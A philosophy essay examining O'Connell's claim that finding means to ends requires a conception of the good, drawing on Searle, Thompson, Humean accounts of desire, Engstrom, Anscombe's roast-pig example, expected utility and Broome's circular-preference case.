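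John Searle imagined a customer who orders a steak with fried potatoes. A perverse enough waiter could bring the steak encased in concrete, or deliver it to the customer's house. The customer has not thought about concrete and has said nothing to exclude it. Searle held that there is no limit to the possible misunderstandings. In *Literal meaning*, first published in 1978, Searle (2012) argued more generally that the literal meaning of a sentence applies only against a set of background assumptions. Other philosophers of language hold that sentences have a meaning of their own, whatever the setting. On either view, the waiter needs more than the words of the order to bring an edible steak to the table.

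These examples show how hard it is to list in advance everything that success requires, but the defender doesn't need a complete list. The waiter could just check whether the customer will be able to eat the steak at the table. That test excludes concrete, home delivery and many pranks that nobody has thought of yet. The missing background concerns what steak is for and how restaurants work. The waiter needs no view about whether eating steak is good, and could serve it properly even while thinking that nobody should eat it.

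Most readers assume that the speaker objects to the dice because gambling is bad for children. A babysitter who learned only the rule "no dice" might teach the children to bet on cards, and one who learned "no gambling" might teach them to dare each other to run across a road. The forbidden games are alike in being unsuitable for children, and it is hard to say what "unsuitable" means without some idea of what would be bad for a child.

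The defender might instead offer the babysitter a factual test, which is to avoid games the parents would object to. A babysitter who knew the parents well could often choose suitable games this way, but only because the parents have already made the judgement. Parents deciding what to teach their own children cannot settle the question by asking what they themselves would object to. Since O'Connell's claim is about finding means to one's own ends, Wittgenstein's example supports it better than the jeans do, but only for ends where success partly consists in doing somebody good.

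It also creates a difficulty for O'Connell. If the speaker didn't need to have the exclusion of dice in mind, perhaps they didn't need to have any conception of the point of the game in mind either, and may just have been able to recognize a bad choice when they saw it.

### Is theory any different?

O'Connell introduces the argument by contrasting practical with theoretical thought. Whether a thing is red depends only on the thing. Someone who recognises a garment as jeans doesn't have to check whether it is also clothing. But being ready to make jeans doesn't settle what the jeans are for or which denim to use.

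But what counts as "red" varies more than this suggests. A red apple is red on the outside, while a red watermelon is red on the inside. A red pen may be a black pen with red ink, and whether it belongs in the box marked "red" depends on whether someone is marking essays or arranging a display. Searle's thesis about background assumptions applies to statements as well as to orders. If shifting success conditions showed that a cook needs a concept of the good, they would seem to show that people need one to sort pens, which is hard to believe. O'Connell could answer that context fixes which concept of red applies and the facts then settle whether something is red, but the defender of the Theoretical Conception can say the same about breaking eggs.

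A further problem with the comparison is that jeans are a kind of clothing, but making jeans is not a kind of winning, so naturally only the first relation is automatic. It would be fairer to compare means and ends with causes and effects. An inch of rain may be enough to fill a barrel but not enough to flood a valley. Whether it is enough depends on which effect we are asking about. The words "an inch of rain" don't specify the effect, but they mean the same thing in both cases.

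Small draws a better contrast between belief and action. If one person infers that the road is wet from the fact that it has rained, and another infers it from the shiny tarmac, they have the same belief. But when someone takes a means to an end, the end is part of what they are doing, and Small suggests that even what counts as doing it may depend on that end. If so, actions depend on their purposes in a way that beliefs do not depend on their grounds. O'Connell was looking for this kind of difference, but it concerns purposes, and Small does not derive it from goodness.

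### Why final ends do not need a further point

If making jeans needs a point before it can have means, being a good friend, which is far vaguer, seems to need one even more. But if every end needed a further end to give it a point, nobody could ever start. O'Connell holds that final ends get their value from nothing beyond themselves, and leaves the question of what makes them good to ethics. The answer might be human nature, the nature of reason, or something like Plato's Form of the Good.

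That explains why a final end needs nothing else to make it valuable, but not how the end gets definite enough to guide anyone. O'Connell offers some help by noting that friendship isn't a task to finish, so there is no point of completion to specify. People also pursue their final ends continuously, because they are always looking for occasions to act on them, and O'Connell thinks they know what they are doing in a particular case through this continuing pursuit. O'Connell adds that final ends already take account of one another, so a person's idea of friendship includes some of the limits set by their other ends.

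Friendship is never finished, but it still needs a standard, because people can get it wrong, for example by flattering a friend who needs to hear the truth. If people learn what friendship requires by being friends for years, perhaps the practice makes the end definite. But a cook who has made omelettes for years has also had plenty of practice, and O'Connell would need to explain why that isn't enough to make the cook's end definite.

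O'Connell's best answer is probably that, for an end like friendship, the standard and the point are the same. Someone can know what an omelette is and see nothing good in making one, but it is much harder to imagine someone who knows what being a good friend takes, even in unfamiliar cases, and has no idea what is good about any of it. "Friendly" is an evaluative concept, so understanding the end already involves seeing it as good in some way, which leaves no further question about its point.

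This works only if all final ends are like friendship. Someone might collect every stamp in a series just to have them all. Perhaps the collector sees something good in a full set, but nobody has to know what that is to see when the album is full, or to work out that the missing stamp is for sale in Leeds. O'Connell also sets aside actions done for pleasure. This is a large exclusion, because pleasure is among the most common reasons people give for what they do, and knowing that someone enjoys an activity often tells us very little about how to do it.

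### From having a purpose to seeing it as good

Frey (2023) offers a quicker route to the conception claim, holding that knowing what one is doing "just is knowing the supposed good of doing it". On Frey's account, the order of means and ends makes an action the action it is and also shows what is good about performing it. If this is right, a reasoner who knows what they are doing, as step 4 requires, already sees it as good, and there is no need to follow the chain to a final end. The word "supposed" allows for people who are wrong about the good, so Frey's route leads to the conception claim but not to the goodness claim.

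However, someone who thinks that a purpose is enough will reject Frey's starting point, and Small's work suggests how. A ten-knot wind is an opportunity for an expert sailor and an obstacle for a beginner. These are practical concepts, because whether something is an opportunity or an obstacle depends on what somebody is trying to do, but they are not obviously evaluative. Anyone who knew where the sailors were heading and how well they could sail could tell whether the wind was an opportunity or an obstacle without considering whether the trip was worth making.

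For jeans, eggs and poison, the determinacy argument supports only the standard claim. It supports a stronger conclusion about being a good friend or choosing a game for one's children, because a reasoner with no evaluative concepts would be missing part of the end itself. O'Connell wants that conclusion to hold for every end, but recognises that an opponent could still accept that ends need something to make them determinate and deny that it has to be a conception of the good. Desire is the obvious alternative. O'Connell tries to exclude it and the other candidates by imagining a series of agents, each with slightly more to work with than the last, and arguing that none of them could find the means to anything.

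## Four imagined reasoners without a concept of the good

O'Connell imagines four reasoners. The simplest has no desires and knows only that it is doing one thing because it is doing another. The second has desires, the third has pleasures, and the last can also think about all its desires together. O'Connell thinks all four fail because they can't tell what would count as achieving their ends.

No one seems to have published a reply to the 2023 chapter on merely instrumental agents, and PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, lists no works that cite O'Connell's 2024 article. The best replies are indirect and come from philosophers writing about other topics, mostly what it takes to satisfy a desire.

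### The naive agent

The philosopher Michael Thompson calls an explanation of an action naive if it mentions only a larger action that the agent is performing. Speaks (2009), in *Naive and sophisticated action theories*, gives the example "I'm breaking those eggs because I'm making an omelette." A sophisticated explanation mentions the agent's mental states, such as wanting an omelette and believing that making one requires breaking eggs. Thompson thinks naive explanations are more basic, and imagines a society that has no other kind.

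According to Speaks (2009), in *Thompson on aspect and the primacy of naive action explanations*, people in this society could explain that they are turning the soil today because they are doing the tomatoes tomorrow, and could say of a man taking a nap that he is organising the peasants. But they have no words for wanting or intending. In Thompson's story, those words come later, once people need to explain what someone is doing without implying that the person will finish it.

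Thompson aimed to show which kind of explanation comes first. Frey lists Thompson among the philosophers who think that acting intentionally requires knowing what one is doing, but not seeing it as good. O'Connell uses the naive agent to argue against holding both views. A naive agent who is breaking eggs can explain that it is making an omelette. But if making the omelette isn't part of anything larger, the agent can't explain any further, because it has no concept of an action's having a point. O'Connell concludes that the agent can't know what would count as making an omelette.

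O'Connell acknowledges that this repeats the determinacy argument. The naive agent's failure follows from that argument, so it can't also support it. Anyone who thinks that "make an omelette" already rules out enough options for an agent to act on it will think that the naive agent can make one.

Thompson's work on verbs gives some support to that view. As Speaks explains, verbs like "make" have two past forms, as in "John was making the omelette" and "John made the omelette". Someone who can use both correctly must be able to tell an unfinished omelette from a finished one. So the naive agent has a standard of success after all, which it got by learning the verb. The standard doesn't settle how runny the omelette should be, but it rules out serving raw eggs in a bowl.

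O'Connell's discussion of pointless actions suggests how O'Connell would answer. Suppose someone kicks a stone in the street for no reason, not even for fun. Nothing settles how far the stone has to go for the kick to succeed, or whether it would matter if the stone were stuck in the ground, even though it seems obvious that the kick succeeds if the foot hits the stone. O'Connell therefore thinks the kick only appears to have a structure of means and ends. We act as if it had a point, much as an actor acts as if they were making an assertion.

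But someone who kicks at the stone and misses can do better next time by looking where they are kicking. Even if they are only pretending to have an end, they can still find means, because a standard can distinguish a hit from a miss while leaving a great deal open.

The naive agent also faces a problem with the word "because". In *Some objections to naive action theory* (2009), Speaks complains that Thompson never explains it. A cook breaks eggs because they are making an omelette, but not in the sense that a man breaks his nose because he tripped on a rug. We could know everything everyone did, and what caused what, without knowing which actions people performed for the sake of other actions. If "because" only means that breaking the eggs is a stage of making the omelette, a reasoner with purely factual knowledge can understand it. If it means something more, such as that the omelette shows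 what is good about breaking the eggs, then the naive agent already has an idea of the good. O'Connell would then be right that finding means requires such an idea, but for Frey's reason rather than because of determinacy.

### Obeying orders without asking why

People often carry out orders without knowing the reasons for them, which suggests that everyone can sometimes work as a naive agent does. O'Connell answers that they always have some idea of what kind of reason there might be. Someone whose friend asks for an omelette will guess from the situation whether the friend wants a quick snack, a gourmet treat or something to display in a shop window. A squad ordered up a hill with no questions allowed still knows that everyone should get there with their equipment intact. They also know not to cartwheel up or sing satirical songs about their commanders to keep their spirits high. O'Connell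 says that they understand the order through norms about the good of a squad, and that a naive agent cannot have such thoughts.

The answer is convincing when an agent knows only the words of an order. A soldier who knew only the phrase "climb that hill" would be dangerous. But the friend's possible reasons are all larger actions, whether grabbing a bite before a train, giving a dinner or dressing a shop window. Explaining one action by a larger one is the one thing naive agents can do, so a naive cook could find out what the friend is doing, which the cook needs to know to get the omelette right.

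An enemy scout could see that a squad that reached the top without its rifles had botched the job. The scout knows what squads are for, even while hoping that this one does badly. So although the phrase "the good of a squad" may make the squad look like a better case for O'Connell, a squad's good in this sense is like butter's being good for frying. A conscript who thinks the whole war is pointless can still know what the squad's good requires.

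Still, someone who follows an order relies on a standard that somebody else has set. The corporal gets it from the captain, and the captain from the general. If the general is a naive agent too, the chain ends with "we are taking the hill" and nothing beyond it. That seems to leave something out, and the natural suggestion is that the general wants the hill.

### A yen to drink paint

The second reasoner wants things. Humeans think an agent needs only a desire to have an end. Sinhababu, for instance, argues that action requires only a desire and a belief about means. Brunero (2023) reports Tenenbaum's more general point that every theory of instrumental rationality starts from some attitude, such as desire or intention, that it does not assess. That attitude sets the "basic standard of success", so if it is desire, people who satisfy their desires are doing well.

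The standard example, from the philosopher Donald Davidson, is a man who has always had a yen to drink a can of paint. Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, holds that the yen partly justifies his drinking it, though only from a point of view that nobody else has to share. Smith treats the yen as a disposition to act rather than a felt craving. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare explain that, on his account, what a desire disposes someone to do depends on what they believe.

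O'Connell objects that wanting to do something doesn't clarify what one wants to do. If you don't know what eating a sandwich would be, learning that you really want to eat one won't help. Smith's definition of desire as a disposition to act doesn't help either, unless we already know what the action would be. O'Connell thinks Humeans have the order backwards, since it takes reasons to make a desire determinate.

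This is a fair criticism of the definition. The problem may be even worse than O'Connell says, because the beliefs that turn a desire into action include beliefs about means. If the man is disposed to do whatever he believes will get him a drink of paint, he must already have beliefs about what would get him one, but the question was how he could acquire those beliefs.

But Humeans can do without the definition. They need to say what makes an outcome satisfy a desire, and how the agent can tell in advance which outcomes will.

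### What would satisfy the desire

O'Connell assumes that a desire is only as definite as the words the agent would use to report it. Recent work on desire suggests that this is wrong. In Fara (2012), *Specifying Desires*, a woman called Fiona wants to catch a fish, but a poisoned minnow would not satisfy her desire. The report that she wants to catch a fish is true, but it leaves out that she wants one she can eat and that is big enough for a meal.

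Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019), in *Getting what you want*, argue for the same conclusion from what people are disposed to do. In their example, Millie is eating a cookie and says she wants some milk, but that the milk in the fridge is spoiled. She doesn't drink it. Grant and Phillips-Brown assume that agents are disposed to do what they believe will satisfy their desires. If any milk would satisfy Millie's desire, she would be disposed to drink the spoiled milk, since she thinks it is the only milk available. She isn't, so her desire must be for something narrower, even though it is true that she wants to drink milk.

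One could object that Millie is disposed to drink it but a stronger desire stops her, such as the desire not to be sick. Portia is in that position, since she wants a Porsche but doesn't buy one because it would ruin her. To avoid this objection, Grant and Phillips-Brown describe Trina, whose neighbour has put up a full-size plastic replica of Michelangelo's *David* in view of her kitchen window. Trina wants someone to plant a tree in her garden by the end of the day, but believes that the only trees available are bonsais. If you offered to plant a bonsai for her, she wouldn't mind either way. She is indifferent because a bonsai isn't the kind of tree she wants, not because another desire is holding her back.

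Something similar is probably true of the man and the paint. Suppose someone has filled his can with cream. If he drinks it and goes home happy, he wanted something thick and white, but if he puts it down and looks for another can, he wanted paint. We can tell how much he wanted from whether he stops after a sip or finishes the can, and if he never checks whether the paint is matt or gloss, either will do. Even if he couldn't say why anyone would want to drink paint, some outcomes would still satisfy his desire and others wouldn't.

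These signs can mislead. He might stop because an ambulance arrives, or get exactly what he wanted and find it disgusting. Grant and Phillips-Brown describe someone who wants their name to live on after they die, and who feels satisfied only once they have reached a goal. This person will never feel satisfied about that goal, because they will be dead when it is reached. So getting what you want is different from feeling that you have got it, and stopping or being disappointed is only evidence of what someone wanted.

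The philosophers David Braun and Jesse Prinz do not accept that desires are more specific than the words used to report them. They think that people who appeal to cases like Millie's confuse satisfying a desire with satisfying the person who has it. On their view, spoiled milk would satisfy Millie's desire but leave Millie herself dissatisfied. This disagreement hardly matters for O'Connell's purposes, because on both views the desire determines whether spoiled milk counts as success.

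### How the agent can tell in advance

A disposition is not much use for planning unless the agent knows about it. If the man discovers only after rejecting the cream that he wanted paint, he learns this too late to help him shop. O'Connell is asking about agents who have to work out what to do before they act.

Fehige (2001), in *Instrumentalism*, defends a view of desire that would help: desires are, roughly, pleasant or unpleasant thoughts, and something matters to a person if picturing it fully and vividly would please them. Richard Brandt and Jaegwon Kim similarly connected wanting something with the joy one would feel at unexpected news that it had happened, and the disappointment at news that it hadn't. On this account, Trina can picture her garden with a tall tree and then with a bonsai, and notice that the bonsai doesn't please her, without having to judge that tall trees are worth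 having.

This also deals with the sandwich example. The agent already knows what various lunches would be like, in as much detail as it can manage, and it uses its reactions to choose which to aim for. It isn't trying to get the meaning of "eat a sandwich" from its desire.

Fehige admits the account needs repairs. Someone might be thrilled by a prospect only because they are on drugs, or because it would lead to something else they care about. Someone in a foul mood might not be pleased by anything. Fehige suggests asking how the person would react in a cool hour, sober and awake, or whether picturing the thing would make them happier than picturing its absence. O'Connell could say that preferring the sober reaction to the drunken one is already a judgement about what is worth wanting. But an agent trying to predict how an outcome will strike it tomorrow can go by the sober reaction simply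 because it expects to be sober tomorrow.

O'Connell could build a stronger argument on the word "appeal". Grant and Phillips-Brown explain Millie's behaviour by noting that the spoiled milk lacks everything she likes about milk, including its mild flavour and smooth texture. Trina wants a tree to block the view, and has always admired the majestic look of big ones. These descriptions sound very much like Anscombe's desirability characterisations. Grant and Phillips-Brown also leave open whether desires just are dispositions, so O'Connell could accept everything they say about Millie and add that her conception of what is good about milk narrows her desire.

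That would be natural to say about Trina, since hiding the statue is a further purpose, but less natural to say about Millie. A toddler who spits out sour milk seems to want milk in the same narrow way, and it would be odd to credit the toddler with a conception of the good of milk. If O'Connell replied that finding the taste nice is already a way of seeing it as good, the claim would be about Tenenbaum's attitude version of the guise of the good, which doesn't require the reasoner to have any evaluative concept.

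O'Connell shows that the words "I just want to" don't specify what would count as success. But O'Connell assumes that a desire contains no more than the words used to report it, and that looks false for the desires involving paint, milk and trees.

The Humean agent has more trouble with friendship. It might delight in the thought of telling its friend that his terrible novel is wonderful and seeing him smile. Its delight shows that it wants him to smile, but not that a good friend would lie to him, and if the agent consulted only its own pleasure, it might never notice the difference.

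### One apple or every apple

O'Connell takes the other two reasoners from Stephen Engstrom's book on Kant, *The Form of Practical Knowledge* (2009). Engstrom contrasts a practical knower, who can set ends without regard to inclination, with a practical thinker, who can't. He believes that humans are practical knowers but that practical thinkers are possible. A practical thinker can form intentions and act on them, but its reason only fills in the details of actions that come from somewhere else. It depends for its motives on sensible desire, which works through pleasure and displeasure. When it bites into an apple, the pleasure leads it to take another bite.

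O'Connell first considers a version of this reasoner that has only single pleasures, and asks where it gets the idea of the action to perform. It can't get the idea from the pleasure, since feeling pleasure in an apple is only a way of being affected by the apple. Engstrom agrees that deciding to pursue something adds an idea of the action that the desire did not contain. The reasoner can't get the idea from reason either, if reason in such a being only fills in the details of actions it already has an idea of.

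Even if the pleasure makes the reasoner do something, O'Connell thinks the reasoner would have no way of telling what to do. Should it get the apple in front of it, or as many apples as possible? Will any apple do, or should it avoid the poisoned ones? According to O'Connell, nothing in the desire rules any of the answers in or out, including the ones that sound absurd, or even makes the reasoner indifferent between them.

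The idea of the action might also come from memory. The reasoner has presumably eaten apples before and can remember that reaching out and biting led to the taste. Pleasure then picks out that action from the others the reasoner remembers doing. O'Connell would object that an idea learned by observation is theoretical and so can't be the idea of an end. But this objection depends on the charge that practical syllogisms equivocate, and the apple example adds no support for that charge.

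Some of the questions have answers. Engstrom's account suggests how many apples to eat, because the pleasure of each bite keeps the reasoner eating and pleasures fade. If two apples taste the same, either will do. The poisoned apple is a harder case because it may taste delicious. But a reasoner that cares only about the taste of apples makes no mistake about means when it eats a delicious one and dies; its behavior is absurd because it has only one desire.

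O'Connell argues that giving the reasoner more desires wouldn't help, because a desire for apples and a desire not to be painfully full can't limit each other if neither is definite to begin with. But this is true only if each desire is completely indefinite and excludes nothing. Desires that each leave a lot open could still narrow one another down, just as *x* + *y* = 10 and *x* − *y* = 2 each leave *x* open but together determine that *x* is 6.

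O'Connell relied on this difference in the case of the squad, whose orders left some things open but not everything. The desire for an apple looks more like those orders than like a blank, because neither a pear nor a blow to the head would satisfy it.

The argument is much stronger if sensible desire is only a pleasant feeling. A reasoner who feels a warm glow in the presence of an apple can't tell from the glow whether to pursue the taste or the apple, or whether an apple-flavoured sweet would do. Fehige sees this problem too, and insists that a desire is pleasure at the thought that something in particular is the case, which requires the person to know what they are thinking about. O'Connell has shown that a reasoner whose feelings weren't about anything could not find means to anything, but few Humeans would count such feelings as desires.

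### All its desires together

The last reasoner is prudent. Engstrom allows that a practical thinker could form an idea of its happiness, made up of all the activities it would enjoy and could manage, and could deliberate about how to achieve that happiness. Perhaps this idea of the whole could make each of the thinker's ends determinate.

O'Connell argues that this reasoner faces a dilemma. Its idea of the whole might contain a principle for organising its desires, such as giving up intense pleasures that will kill it young for gentler ones that last. That principle would help, but it expresses a view about what sort of life is worth living, so the reasoner would no longer be merely instrumental. If its idea of the whole is instead just the collection of its desires, it is no better off than the apple-eater, and its ends remain indeterminate.

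If the apple-eater's desires were partly definite all along, the second half of the dilemma is not a problem. The reasoner can know what an apple is without an idea of the whole. It needs such an idea only to keep its plans from conflicting, and a collection of desires and a calendar might be enough for that.

The first half is harder to dismiss. O'Connell is right that the idea of the whole has to add something, because the strengths of the reasoner's present desires don't determine how it should count the future. Adding up pleasure over a lifetime favours the gentle life, while caring mostly about the next few months favours the intense one. A Humean could say that the principle comes from the desires themselves, because they differ in strength and the reasoner can aim for as much satisfaction as possible, but that aim still requires a choice between these ways of counting. A numerical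 ranking of outcomes wouldn't settle the choice either, unless somebody had already made it when constructing the ranking.

It may not add a concept of the good, though. The reasoner might just be built to count next year's pleasures the same as today's, without ever thinking that this is a good way to live. In discussing how a person's final ends fit together, O'Connell objects that a reasoner would have to find principles of this kind, such as harmony among its ends, worth following. But if a reasoner could follow a principle only by seeing something good in following it, it would also have to see something good in taking means to its ends before it could take any. O'Connell rightly thinks that treating harmony as one more end leads to a regress of further ends, and the simplest way to avoid the regress is to allow that reasoners can follow some principles without aiming at them.

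### What the four could still do

If these replies are right, the four reasoners could do quite a lot, though not the same things.

| Reasoner | What it has to go on | What it could still do | Where it would get stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive agent | The larger action it is engaged in | Repeat a recipe that has worked, tell when the dish is finished, and follow orders if it knows what the person giving them is doing | Anything its task leaves open |
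| Humean agent | Its reactions to outcomes it can picture | Reject a method because of the result it would bring, and look for another | Ends like friendship, where its reactions may be wrong |
| Practical thinker with single pleasures | What it enjoys, and what led to it last time | Go back to what pleased it, and stop when the pleasure fades | Giving up one pleasure for another |
| Prudent practical thinker | All its desires, and a way of combining them | Plan for next year, and put off a treat | Whether its way of combining them is a good one |

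How well the naive agent copes with a surprise depends on how it thinks of its end. If it thinks of making an omelette as a series of learned steps, it will be helpless when the frying pan is missing. If it thinks of an omelette as a result, such as eggs that have set in one piece, it can ask what else would set them and try a baking tin. It doesn't need a concept of the good for this, but it needs to know which features of an omelette matter. That might be part of knowing what "omelette" means, or somebody might have to tell it.

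All four could also find the means to an end that somebody else had specified completely, as an artificial planner does, although the two practical thinkers might not bother to use them. If an order slip specified every detail of an omelette, each could search what it knows for a method that met every condition. If the prudent reasoner found several, it could choose the one it would enjoy most. The naive agent would have no basis for choosing and would probably use the first one it thought of.

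## Choosing among means that would all work

Anscombe imagined a man who burns down the house to roast a pig. Nearly everyone agrees that he has gone wrong, but it is hard to say how, because the fire does roast the pig.

Charles Lamb told an older version of the joke in *A Dissertation upon Roast Pig*. A boy playing with fire burns down his father's cottage with piglets inside, and so discovers roast pork. The neighbours burn down their own houses to make more, until a sage works out that a pig can be cooked without burning a house. Lamb's villagers lack a piece of causal knowledge, but Anscombe's man may have a working oven and know how to use it, so teaching him more about cooking wouldn't help.

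### What is wrong with the fire

If a means is an action that makes its end more likely, then burning down a house is an excellent means of cooking dinner, because a house fire is less likely to go out than an oven. The fire wastes the house, but that matters only to someone who wants the house for something else.

More plausibly, the fire is a good means to dinner but disastrous for other things the man wants. Small discusses another of Anscombe's examples, in which a man over sixty reasons that vitamin X is good for men of his age, that pigs' tripes are full of it, and that there are some in front of him, so he'll have some. Small points out that further facts can undermine this reasoning even if every premise is true. The man may be a vegetarian or already full, or the tripes may be high in cholesterol or somebody else's dinner. By contrast, adding premises to a valid deduction never makes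 it invalid.

Cholesterol makes the tripes a worse means to health. His vegetarianism is also a reason not to eat them, though it doesn't make them any worse for his health. Losing the house seems more like his vegetarianism, in that it is a reason against the means but doesn't make it less effective.

O'Connell favours a third diagnosis, that the man isn't pursuing the final end his dinner is meant to serve. If that end is health, and health includes shelter as well as food, then burning down his own house defeats it. O'Connell therefore changes the example so that the man burns down his neighbour's house. One could say that this fire serves his health but neighbourliness counts against it. O'Connell thinks it more natural to say that health gained by wronging other people isn't what a decent person means by health, and so isn't what such a person pursues.

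This is hard to believe about health. A doctor who examined the man the next day would find him well fed, and if he had been starving, the pork would have saved his life. As with the stolen anniversary ring, it seems simpler to say that he got what he was after in a way he shouldn't have.

O'Connell's diagnosis also makes it hard to describe real conflicts. Suppose a surgeon misses a friend's wedding to operate on a stranger. If friendship, as the surgeon understands it, never requires anything that other ends forbid, then it didn't require the surgeon to attend the wedding. Yet most surgeons would apologise. O'Connell could reply that friendship requires the apology, but an apology makes sense only if the friend has lost something.

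### Do final ends already fit together?

O'Connell supports the third diagnosis with an argument about what would stop the man from lighting the fire. Suppose nothing in the man's idea of health counts against burning down the neighbour's house. Neighbourliness does, but then he has two conflicting ends. He might rank one above the other, but O'Connell replies that a person may treat both as absolute concerns. So the man can seem to need a third end, which is to pursue the other two in harmony.

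That leads to a regress. The man now has three ends: health, neighbourliness and harmony. If health and neighbourliness didn't already include their fit with each other, it is unclear why they should include their fit with harmony. He would need a fourth end to reconcile the three, then a fifth, and so on. O'Connell concludes that final ends must include their fit with one another from the start. Pursuing one properly means pursuing them all properly, so their goodness is also a unity, which O'Connell suggests calling "the good".

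If this is right, a merely instrumental reasoner could know everything about ovens and arson and still have no basis for preferring the oven, because that preference would depend on understanding how the reasoner's ends are good together.

But the regress starts only if harmony is itself an end that must be reconciled with the others. Harmony could instead be a principle that a reasoner follows without aiming at it, as the prudential reasoner might. Similarly, someone who has the dentist at ten and a haircut at eleven keeps the two apart without making a third appointment to do so. Decision theory includes a principle of this kind.

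### Ranking whole outcomes

Decision theorists don't treat dinner and the house as separate ends that need reconciling. They consider complete outcomes, each of which settles everything the reasoner cares about, and give each one a number called its utility. Write P(o | a) for the probability of outcome o if the reasoner does a, and U(o) for the utility of o. The expected utility of a is

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) U(o),

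where the sum runs over all the possible outcomes. The reasoner chooses the action with the highest total.

Suppose the oven roasts the pig with probability 0.95 and the fire with probability 0.99. Dinner is worth 10, losing the house is worth −1,000, and the oven never sets the house on fire.

| Outcome | Utility | Probability with the oven | Probability with the fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner, house standing | 10 | 0.95 | 0 |
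| No dinner, house standing | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Dinner, house lost | −990 | 0 | 0.99 |
| No dinner, house lost | −1,000 | 0 | 0.01 |

If only dinner counts, the fire wins by 9.9 to 9.5. Once the house counts too, the results are:

- EU(oven) = 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 = 9.5
- EU(fire) = 0.99 × (−990) + 0.01 × (−1,000) = −990.1

Burning the house would be better than using the oven only if the house were worth less than 0.4, a twenty-fifth of the value of a dinner. In Lamb's village, nobody has thought of an oven and the alternative is no pork at all. Burning is therefore worthwhile for any house worth less than 9.9, so the villagers were right to build cheap ones.

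The reasoner can also use the same numbers in situations nobody prepared it for. Suppose it learns that the oven burns the house down one time in 200. That lowers the oven's expected utility by 5, to 4.5, so a cold supper worth 5 is now the better choice. The reasoner gives up roast pork to protect the house, although it has no rule about faulty ovens.

"Utility" may sound like another word for goodness, but the numbers can come from preferences alone. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that if someone's preferences between gambles are consistent in certain ways, there are utilities for which that person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. To find the figure for the house, set going without dinner at 0 and having dinner at 10, with the house standing in both cases. Then offer the reasoner a gamble in which it will either get dinner or lose the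 house and go hungry. Suppose it is indifferent between this gamble and simply going without dinner when the chance of losing the house is 1 in 101. The gamble must then be worth 0 as well, so

(100/101) × 10 + (1/101) × U(house lost, no dinner) = 0,

which makes the utility of losing the house −1,000. Anyone who would run a risk of nearly one per cent of losing their house for a pork dinner is reckless, so a realistic figure would count much more heavily against the fire. But the method requires only that the reasoner prefer some prospects to others. It never has to think that houses are good.

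The table doesn't include harmony. The ranking of outcomes already accounts for both dinner and the house, so the reasoner needs no third end to reconcile them and the regress never starts. O'Connell is right that a reasoner has to pursue each end in light of the others. But in this example dinner is worth 10 whether or not the house burns down, and the fire is still a very effective way to get it. This supports the diagnosis that the fire is a good means to dinner even though setting it would be terrible.

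Expected utility doesn't suit ends that someone treats as absolute. If a reasoner would refuse any chance of losing the house, however small, for any dinner, no finite number represents its preferences. It could still rank outcomes by the house first and use dinner to break ties. O'Connell's person, however, regards both health and neighbourliness as absolute, and can't rank one above the other if the only way to avoid starving is to burn down the neighbour's house. It isn't clear that a unity of final ends would help. Whether the person burns the house or starves, O'Connell would have to say that the end they gave up never really required them to act otherwise.

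*Practical Rationality and the Limits of Instrumentalism* (1996) defends the more general view that a complete theory of practical rationality needs no theory of value. According to the dissertation, some arguments about whether a final end is rational are really about whether something is a means to another end or a part of one. On this view, the man who burns down his own house overlooks something he needs for sleeping, keeping dry and cooking his next pig. The dissertation adds that instrumentalism permits people to pursue only the desires they deem most important, not every fleeting one. The word "deem" is awkward for an instrumentalist because it sounds like a judgement of worth. An instrumentalist who wants to keep value out of the theory has to take "most important" to mean only "highest in the person's ranking".

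The table also doesn't show differences between reasoners who assign the same numbers for different reasons. Suppose two of them give the loss of a neighbour's house a utility of −1,000, one because it fears prison and the other because burning the house would wrong the neighbour. Both use the oven. Now suppose the neighbour is abroad and nobody would ever find out who lit the fire. The reasoner that fears prison no longer has any reason not to light it. Doing so would be no mistake about means, but the other reasoner would still refuse.

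Nobody has ranked every possible outcome, so a reasoner has to extend its ranking to new cases. If it cares only about avoiding prison, it will do this badly by most people's standards, much as a machine with an incomplete objective can break things its designers forgot to mention. Understanding why arson is wrong would help with the new cases, but a reasoner without that understanding would also get many of them right if it hated to see its neighbours suffer.

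### Which differences between outcomes matter

Utilities exist only if preferences don't run in a circle, and whether preferences are circular depends on what counts as the same outcome. *Can a Humean be moderate?* (Broome 1993) argues that this is a problem for anyone who thinks reason requires nothing of preferences except consistency.

Broome gives the example of a traveller called Maurice. If the choice is between Rome and mountaineering, Maurice prefers Rome because mountains frighten him. If it is between Rome and staying at home, he prefers home because sightseeing bores him. But if it is between mountaineering and staying at home, he prefers mountaineering because he thinks staying would be cowardly.

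So Maurice seems to prefer home to Rome, Rome to the mountains, and the mountains to home. No three numbers can represent these preferences, since each would have to be higher than the next and the last higher than the first. And if he would pay a pound for each swap, he could trade Rome for home, home for the mountains, and the mountains for Rome, and end up where he started with three pounds less.

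Maurice can reply that "home" isn't a single outcome. Staying at home after turning down Rome is pleasant, while staying at home after turning down the mountains is shameful. His ranking is then:

1. Home, having turned down Rome
2. Rome
3. Mountaineering
4. Home, having turned down mountaineering

This ranking is not circular, and four descending numbers can represent it. But whenever preferences seem circular, one can likewise split an outcome in two according to what else was on offer. If every such difference may count, a requirement of consistency rules out no pattern of choices.

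Broome concludes that consistency constrains preferences only once we have settled which differences between outcomes may rationally matter. We should treat two outcomes as distinct only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. Perhaps cowardice is such a difference and the colour of the travel brochure isn't. But then reason sometimes requires people to be indifferent, and a follower of Hume was supposed to do without such requirements on the content of preferences.

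The example is even more awkward for the merely instrumental reasoner than for most Humeans. Like "cruel," "cowardly" is an evaluative concept, so this reasoner couldn't explain the difference between the two ways of staying at home as Maurice does.

A Humean can answer that preferences themselves settle which differences matter. Whether Maurice's two ways of staying at home are different outcomes then depends on whether he prefers one to the other. Broome replies that Maurice could never choose between them, because what he turned down is part of each outcome. No one could offer him "home, having turned down Rome" and "home, having turned down mountaineering" as alternatives. If his choices can't reveal a preference between them, it is hard to say what makes it true that he has one, other than his judgement that one is worse.

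But there are other ways to find out what someone prefers. Fehige's account of desire suggests that Maurice could picture both evenings at home and notice that one makes him squirm. Or a friend could ask him which brochure he would rather throw away, given that he is staying in either way. A reasoner without the concept of cowardice could also squirm at some evenings and avoid them for that reason.

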